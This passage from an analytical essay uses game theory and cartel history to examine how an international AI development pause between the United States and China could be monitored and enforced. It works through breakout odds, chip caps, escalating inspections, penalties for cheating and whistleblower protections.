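Cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9, when the window reaches its critical length of 6.89 months. The payoff from racing is 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

A breakout would still probably succeed with this amount of monitoring. At the start of the pause, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a programme that needs only 12 to succeed. A breakout at the deterrence threshold succeeds 68% of the time, and the 32% chance of ending up in a race deters it. Even if both countries put their entire gain from cooperating into monitoring at the start, a breakout would still succeed 51% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would cost each country 5.2, more than three times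 its gain from cooperating. So if a government underestimated how much its rival wanted control, it could face a breakout that would probably succeed.

### What moves the date

The month in which cooperation stops being supportable depends heavily on some assumptions and hardly at all on others.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
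| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would need 36 months, not 18, to go from 0 to 1 | 19.1 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |
| The countries are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
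| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Halving the cost of monitoring may help even more than the table shows. The example assumes a 36-month pause, and a breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause ended, so the game no longer applies after that month.

A follower with the leader's computing power, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, though an agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much. If the two countries are equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheating country ahead at once, so Gan asks instead how large a lead would be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement is possible.

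Near-equality usually helped cartels, but here it leaves less time to retaliate. Growing computing power would also speed up the leader's restart, much as idle capacity helped firms retaliate. But in this game, a restart either restores an even race or comes too late to matter. The model therefore includes how growing hardware helps the cheater but not how it helps the other side respond.

Unequal prospects in a race also make an agreement harder to reach. A follower that expects to lose has less to gain from cooperating, because it gets the same smaller share of control under the agreement, and more to gain from a breakout. By Gan's formulas, no agreement could start if the leader expected more than about 62% of control. The United States might well expect that much if it has nine times China's computing power, as Parrack estimates.

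The leader could offer the follower something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have renounced nuclear weapons with civilian nuclear power. A leader that paid its rival to stop could quit paying once it was far enough ahead. If it shares technology instead, the rival keeps up well enough to resume the race, and this threat keeps the leader from breaking the pact. The paper finds that such a pact can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. When the rewards of winning are high, however, it works only if the gap between the countries is neither too large nor too small.

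The example may overstate the gain from matched safety research. In Gan's simulations, this research lowers the risk of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by about a third. The example applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk underlying the payoff table, lowering it to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, the shortest workable window falls to 5.44 months, and the date moves to month 25.5. If the 10% risk fell by only the simulated 0.7 percentage points, the date would move to about month 20.

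### When restarting is too dangerous

The threat to restart works only if the compliant country would carry it out. In the example, the country's payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits. But restarting also raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. If a race carried a risk of more than about 53%, with the other numbers unchanged, waiting would be the better choice and the threat would no longer be credible.

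The scenario behind the example is more dangerous than that, with an 80% risk of catastrophe in the simulations if the race begins at the start. At that risk, racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, while waiting is worth at least 0, even if it is just as risky. A follower that broke out early in the pause could therefore expect no response, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. Gan finds that the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months and that cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. Something other than the threat would have to sustain the agreement for the first six months. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible immediately, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half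 as much.

Danger can also remove the temptation to cheat. If the risk from advancing alone were more than 34%, instead of 20%, a breakout would be worth less than cooperation, and neither country would need monitoring to deter it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two states that each choose to race or pause, also allows for the drawbacks of winning to outweigh its benefits.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about high risk. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety level, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, safety improves at half the speed of a full race, and the chance of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Keeping pace with safety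 then raises profits by 5% a year, so both firms do better by keeping pace than by racing if the chance of disaster is more than about 5% a year.

When the risk of disaster is low, the firms always race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when the risk is high, only pacing is. The threat to catch up remains credible at any level of risk because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm that is behind can race to catch up without making a disaster more likely.

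Whether high risk helps or hurts an AI agreement therefore depends partly on where the danger comes from. If it comes from the most capable system in the world, a country can catch up with a rival that cheated while adding little risk. If each programme is a separate chance for something to go wrong, a second programme adds to the danger, as it does in Gan's example. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

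*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that an AI race has no equivalent of nuclear retaliation. In its model, the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, dominates the other completely if the system does what that country wants. If the system is out of control, both countries suffer. Waiting prevents neither outcome. This argument applies once a country has developed AGI, and it does not rule out a response while the secret programme is still running.

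The response could also be sabotage instead of a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which each country would sabotage a rival's attempt to pull ahead. Sabotage avoids the danger of a second training programme, but they warn that better surveillance may make covert sabotage impossible. A country might then consider firing missiles at a data centre and risk nuclear war. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models sabotage as a choice each country can make at any time, whether or not the other has broken an agreement. In the simplest version of the model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but both choose sabotage.

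### What the cheat keeps if inspectors find it in time

In Gan's game, a government caught within the window keeps none of its secret progress, unlike a firm that has built a permanent plant. Both countries return to the race they would have had without an agreement. But by the model's own progress equation, a follower caught after six months would already have closed about 60% of the gap.

We can add a lasting advantage in the same way as in the original duopoly. Let a government that inspectors catch in time earn R + s instead of R. It then complies if

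e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R − s)/(B − R − s).

| Lasting advantage, s | Shortest workable window in months | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| 0.2 | 7.8 | About 15 |
| 0.5 | 9.6 | About 8 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | Never supportable |

No agreement can start if s is more than about 0.76, roughly half of what each country gains from cooperating. If s is 1.5, even certain discovery would not deter a breakout. The table also assumes that the other country still earns 1.0 in the race. If it lost as much as the cheating country gained, it would rather wait than restart once s passed 0.4, so the threat of retaliation would disappear.

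Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make the first defector's advantage the centre of their analysis. They value cooperation at 1 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. Let U be the value of winning a race, p the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first country to defect would win if there were no catastrophe. Cooperation is stable if

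U × (1 − p) × q < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, defection is worthwhile only when the first defector has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, this threshold falls to 56%. Under this condition, no head start is large enough if p exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is one-third when U is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give this limit as 1/U, or two-thirds, which does not follow from their inequality.

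The paper acknowledges that a country would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% would fall to about 68%, so defection would be somewhat more tempting.

Aarne and Petrie's condition takes the first defector's chance of winning as given, whereas Gan's model shows how monitoring and the response window could determine it. At the deterrence threshold, a breakout succeeds 68% of the time and otherwise leads to an even race, so the cheater gains control about 84% of the time if there is no catastrophe. That exceeds Aarne and Petrie's 74%, but cooperation still holds because the example assumes greater risks of catastrophe and deducts development costs from the cheater's payoff.

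The way an agreement restricts training can also affect this chance. Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that only verify how countries use their chips with agreements that build the rules into the chips themselves. Built-in rules prevent most violations, but if one country got around them, its lead could grow while its rival unlocked its own chips. They conclude that verification alone is probably more stable, because the other side can respond as soon as it detects a breach. The exception would be an advance so fast that even a few hours' head start was decisive, which they considered implausible in 2025.

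*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that repeatedly choose between normal development and a faster, riskier kind until one of them builds AGI. The model leaves out lasting gains. Suppose coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The extra 20 percentage points are worth 2, so if the countries chose only once, restraint would be stable only if the shared harm from risky AGI was more than 2.

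If the countries choose repeatedly, one that accelerates can expect its rival to accelerate from the next round onwards. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, and the benefits of progress before then don't depend on what the countries do. Accelerating first then helps a country only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, so its expected gain is 0.4, and a shared loss of only 0.4 is enough to sustain restraint.

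This is a flow gain, because each round's chances depend only on what the countries do in that round. If one round of secret acceleration also left the cheating country with a 60% chance of winning the later race, its expected gain would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.2. The shared cost would then have to be three times as high. Abraham and colleagues mention a growing stock of knowledge as a possible extension, but they have in mind its effect on when AGI arrives.

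### Invented stakes and a single decision

Gan says the values of survival and control are not based on evidence, and the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates are very sensitive to those values. If control is worth 3 instead of 4, cooperation can be sustained until about month 30. If it is worth 6, cooperation ends at about month 12. Governments would probably also disagree about the right number, and each would have to guess what the other believed.

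The game covers only one review of the agreement, when both countries choose whether to comply until the end. It has no discount factor and no later rounds, so neither side can reward the other for years of compliance. Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, as in the cartel models.

But looking ahead could also undo the agreement. The example gives cooperation its full value of 2.5, as if the pause would last all 36 months, but cooperation can't be sustained past the halfway point. Governments that foresaw this would value the agreement less from the beginning. If complying were worth less than about 2.26, neither would pay for the monitoring needed at the start. A 16% chance of a race worth 1.0 later replacing the agreement would lower the value that far. This calculation is rough because safety research in the meantime would make a later race less dangerous and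 so worth more.

False alarms would have a similar effect, but this game doesn't include them. By the same rough calculation, false alarms that restarted the race would have to occur less than once every 17 years on average.

In the model, governments can only pause or advance, so it can't show whether a looser cap would last longer, as partial restraint did in the duopoly. The cost of monitoring includes resources but not the exposure of military or commercial secrets to inspectors. If that exposure raised the total cost by about three-quarters, the agreement could not start.

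Inspectors may have to prove that a country has stopped, as well as find out if it has started again. The game covers only the second task. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another paper by Fudenberg and Koh, suggests why the first could matter. In its model, each of two firms would stop developing a dangerous technology if it knew the other would stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, each loses too much by stopping first, and both may race until disaster strikes. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because firms that only partly trust each other may then wait for proof that the other has stopped. But if monitoring is fast enough, it becomes possible again for them to stop together.

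The benefits of the pause also depend on whether the first country to reach the top of the capability scale ends the danger from the other's programme. If it does, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% in Gan's simulations. If both programmes continue to the top, the pause lowers the risk from 99% to 79%.

The most questionable assumption may be that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader after a year. It then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. When the leader restarts on schedule, it passes the follower and reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6.

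A breakout by the follower is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to disable its rival's programme. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to bring victory. If only reaching the top first matters, the follower in this example has little reason to cheat. The main danger would then be a secret advance by the leader, whose response window Gan assumes instead of calculating.

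## Agreement terms that reduce the lasting gain

In Gan's model, a pause becomes harder to sustain mainly because the follower's computing power doubles every six months while both countries comply. If a limit on hardware stopped the follower from adding chips, a secret programme would need about 15 months to catch up, whenever it began. If the limit let the follower's computing power double once a year, the catch-up time would still be about 7.7 months at the end of a 36-month pause, above the critical value of 6.89 months. Under either limit, the agreement could last the full 36 months instead of 18.9.

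### Limiting chips as well as training

The November 2025 draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits both chips and how they are used. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Each country would have 120 days to bring into declared sites every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, could also cap chip production so that countries could replace old chips but not build up enough to leave the agreement and race to build superintelligence.

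Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement has large drawbacks. The world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, industry and investors would lose money, inspections might expose secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. Some governments might also abuse their new powers to monitor researchers. The main argument for a stricter agreement is that the draft leaves too many chips in place. If countries destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a cheating government might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose monitoring instead so that people could keep using existing AI.

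A country could also leave the agreement with its chips, as the United Arab Emirates left OPEC with its oil capacity. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues admit this would be hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that let each side permanently shut off the other's chips.

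Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to hardware. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends it through a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Both countries move their chips to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect, but the total number of chips keeps growing. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

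Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the growing stock of chips would make a breakdown far more dangerous. Under the plan, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway acceleration in AI research about five times as fast. An acceleration that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

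The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* supports letting hardware grow because a secret project can learn new methods from others but cannot copy their chips. If a government hid 1.5% of the chips and the declared stock then grew 100-fold, the hidden share would fall to about 0.015%. The discussion also acknowledges that limiting computing power instead of methods would be easier to enforce and would make a breakdown less dangerous. Extra chips therefore help against a secret project but increase the danger if the agreement collapses openly, much as spare capacity both strengthened and endangered a price cartel.

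Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", the threat that both sides would lose their chips if the agreement broke down. This threat is weaker against a government that has already hidden some chips. If each side destroyed every chip it could find, that government would own most of what was left.

### How low a cap can go

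Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if dangerous training comes to need much less computing power than it does today. Finding hidden chips gets harder, because sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s look more like ordinary buildings the smaller they are.

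Four of the proposals they compare set a strict cap on training. The 2025 draft sets the lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP, another sets 10²⁵, and two set 10²⁷. The table combines these caps with their findings on visibility. It assumes, as the draft does, 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which is about 2.5 times as fast as the rate assumed earlier.

| Hidden H100s | What an observer would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
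|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Equipment that fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant that satellites can usually identify | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years |

A cap of 10²⁷ would be fairly easy to enforce, but it might restrain very little. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶, according to Kaplan, its chief science officer. A cap of 10²⁴ would restrain much more, but a government could break it with equipment in a shipping container. A government that actively conceals its sites might also be able to break the higher cap. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out such sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, and 100,000 could reach 10²⁷ in about four months.

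A strict cap therefore has to rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. The cheating side's hidden stock would then shrink, because AI chips typically last only a few years and that side could not replace them.

Better training methods would help a secret programme. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁴ in five years, so a secret programme could reach it without exceeding the cap. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the computing power needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut it about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

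The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It leaves applied work, such as medical diagnosis, unrestricted. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and check where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But they call research bans "normally a bad idea" and concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed.

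Plan A, by contrast, requires developers to publish their research. A cheating government could then gain less from methods its rival had never seen, but it could use everyone else's discoveries while hiding its own. Critics also worry that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to train dangerous systems on modest hardware.

### Inspections that increase on schedule

In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout doubles in the first two years of a pause, from 0.032 to 0.067 findings a month. An agreement with a fixed amount of inspection would become too weak even if it started out strong enough.

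The 2025 draft has this problem. Besides continuous monitoring at declared sites, it allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" of suspected sites in each country per year, with access within 24 hours. If each inspection had a 2% chance of finding an existing secret programme, relying on challenge inspections alone would require about 19 a year at the start and 32 after 18 months, well over the limit of 20.

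Only the Executive Council can raise the limit, and it must reach consensus to do so or to approve a challenge inspection. As long as the United States and China are its only members, the draft lets either block an inspection of itself when the other most needs access. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own intelligence agencies, but neither could force an inspection through the Council.

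Governments could avoid part of this problem by agreeing when they sign that inspections will increase every six months unless both sides choose to hold them steady. Neither side could then block an increase by refusing to negotiate. However, the added inspections would expose more military and commercial secrets as the pause continues. A limit on new chips would reduce the need for these increases.

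### A ceiling that rises

A looser limit may hold when full restraint can't, because a cheater gains less by breaking it. Under Plan A, for example, both countries raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate from the early 2030s, and everyone in the world can use the resulting systems.

Unlike a complete pause, a rising ceiling also makes a secret lead lose value. By the formula Tadepalli used for software progress, a project with 1.5% of a country's chips and all its research labour would advance at about 15% of the country's full speed. With only a tenth of the labour, it would advance at about 4%. A ceiling that rose faster than the hidden project advanced would leave it behind. But the project might advance faster than these estimates if it used the permitted AI systems for its own research.

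In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stops rising at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and the two countries spend about ten years making more advanced AI safe. A secret lead would again keep its value during that time. *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That would leave little margin if the safety work took twenty years instead of ten.

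A higher ceiling also allows more capable systems, and nobody knows exactly how capable they can become before they are dangerous. Scher and colleagues want to stop well before that point, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use existing systems as well as the training of new ones. If the greatest danger lies just below the ceiling, partial restraint is a poor compromise.

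Agreeing on the ceiling might be harder still. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that countries that share a danger can still disagree about who should be ahead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington may find those terms unacceptable. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing suggests that a leader might still accept some catching up because a rival that keeps pace can punish a breach.

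### Making the cheat repay

Cartels have often required members that sold too much to compensate the others. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) documents this practice in many industries. In the citric acid cartel of 1991–1995, a firm that exceeded its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from firms that had sold less than theirs. At one meeting, members decided that Haarmann and Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 charged a country $4 for each ton above its quota and paid $2 for each ton below it.

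In the original duopoly, such a rule can replace a price war. A firm that produces 3/8 instead of 1/4 gains 1/64 and reduces its partner's profit by 1/32. If it must pay its partner 1/4 for each extra unit, it owes 1/32, which exactly covers the partner's loss and is twice what the firm gained by cheating.

A firm that must pay for extra sales also has a reason to hide them. Ajinomoto, a member of the lysine cartel, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. Harrington and Skrzypacz explain that false reports are easy to deter when everyone knows the total size of the market. If the reported sales don't add up to that total, the firms know that someone has lied and can all stop cooperating. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that truthful reports and compensation can sustain a cartel even when the total is uncertain, provided demand is not too volatile. Their earlier 2007 paper covered the simpler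 case in which firms can see each other's sales.

This approach could work for AI chips. Factory records show how many were made, and the stocks that countries declare should add up to that total. Knowledge has no equivalent total, so an inspector can't tell from the declared methods whether any are missing. Knowledge also has no unit like a ton of citric acid, and a government that hands over a training method still knows it.

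When a gain lasts, a payment that cancels it can also fall far short of the innocent firm's losses. In the permanent-plant example with a lag of ten periods, a payment of 0.12 on discovery would cancel the cheat's gain. By then, the innocent firm's past and future losses are worth about 1.46, or nearly 12 periods of profit under the agreement. The cheat has no reason to pay even the smaller amount, because it can keep its plant and refuse any new agreement.

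The firms could solve this by each depositing at least 0.12, about one period's profit, with a third party when they sign. The deposit would deter cheating but would not fully compensate the victim. Governments could use chips as the deposit. Scher and colleagues suggest placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the infrastructure if a party withdrew. But a government would then depend on a foreign country for computing power it might need in a crisis.

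### After a secret training run

If inspectors discover a secretly trained model, the compliant side has several ways to restore the balance, and each leaves something behind.

| Remedy | What it needs | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The compliant side trains its own model | Chips, staff and enough time | Two systems above the agreed limit |
| The cheating side shares its model and methods | Proof that it has shared everything | Two governments with the same dangerous system |
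| The cheating side deletes the model | Proof that no copy survives | Methods and know-how |
| The cheating side gives up chips | Control over the chips it has left | A model that it can run and improve only slowly |

Sharing is the fastest of these remedies, and even incomplete sharing could help. In the version of Gan's game with a lasting advantage, reducing that advantage from 0.5 to 0.2 would extend the agreement from about month 8 to about month 15. But after sharing the model, the two governments would need a new, higher limit. If the model was too dangerous to exist, sharing it would make matters worse.

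Giving up chips avoids this problem. Suppose the cheating government has a lead worth six months of work at full speed, and its rival resumes training. By Tadepalli's formula, if the cheating government kept half its chips, it would advance at 73% of its former speed, and its rival would catch up in about 22 months. Catching up would take about 13 months if it kept a quarter of its chips, and about nine if it kept a tenth. So even a large confiscation would take time to work, and the lead might be decisive before then.

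The 2025 draft lets the Executive Council require a violator to give up hardware. The council again needs consensus, so an accused superpower could veto its own penalty. The draft's last resort is "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. A country could take these without the council's approval, but taking them against a nuclear power would risk war.

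Plan A leaves more of this open. One of its authors, replying to a critic on the forum page *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, describes the arrangement as transparent research and mutual compute destruction, with governments handling everything else case by case. A government considering a breach might reasonably expect to negotiate good terms afterwards, as the cheating firm could in the permanent-plant example. Fixing the remedy in advance would weaken that expectation, especially if inspectors already controlled the chips the violator would lose.

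### Confessions and whistleblowers

Harrington (2004), in *Detecting Cartels*, notes that some cartels are discovered because a participant or employee comes forward. Competition authorities encourage this through leniency programmes, which reduce or cancel the penalty for the first member to confess. These programmes work largely by making members distrust each other. Suppose a cartel is worth 30 to each of two firms, after allowing for the risk that the authorities discover it on their own. A firm pays nothing if it confesses first and 100 if the other firm does. Each firm will then confess if it thinks there is more than a 23% chance that the other will.

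In an AI agreement, leniency would aim to expose secret training programmes. A government that confessed to running one could receive milder treatment, but only if it gave up the model. A cartel member that escapes a fine has usually stopped earning its illegal profit, whereas a government that kept its model would still have most of what it cheated for. Leniency is therefore better suited to the people who work on the programme.

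The draft agreement protects employees, officials and suppliers who report violations, along with their families. It cancels confidentiality contracts that would silence them and requires other countries to offer asylum. Scher and colleagues leave out cash rewards because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes how these protections can also let employees credibly confirm what their employers say about AI development, which could help a compliant government prove its compliance.

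Whether staff report the programme often enough to meet the rate needed in Gan's example depends heavily on its size. If each person has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it, a staff of 500 produces an average of 0.21 reports a month, three times the rate needed even after two years. A staff of 150 produces 0.063, which is enough for about the first 22 months. A staff of 50 produces 0.021, which is too few even at the start. These figures assume that people decide independently and that inspectors believe them.

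A whistleblower would have to rely partly on the government that was cheating. That government could hold employees at an isolated site or threaten their relatives, and whistleblower protections would help only those who could get a message out. Secret programmes might also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research. Whistleblowers can therefore supplement inspections but not replace them.

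### Whether fear removes the temptation

All these terms assume that governments want to cheat. A government that believed advanced AI could kill everyone might not want to build it, and would then need little monitoring. But if it agreed to a cap well below the level it feared, it might still cheat, because a system slightly above the cap could put it ahead of its rival without coming close to that level.

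Gan's payoffs help show when each argument is right. They give each country half of strategic control if both cooperate, and the next table shows how much control a successful secret advance would have to bring to be worth more than that.

| Risk of catastrophe from the secret advance | Share of control that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 67% |
| 20% | More than 78% |
| 30% | More than 93% |
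| 34% or more | No share is enough |

A low cap makes a small breach safer, so fear of advanced AI alone does not remove the temptation to cheat. The low cap also makes the breach less useful, because a slightly better system is less likely to bring two-thirds of control. Cheating is most tempting when a government thinks it can gain a large military or economic advantage well below the level at which AI becomes uncontrollable. Its rival can't see whether it believes this, so even two governments that fear advanced AI would probably want to inspect each other.
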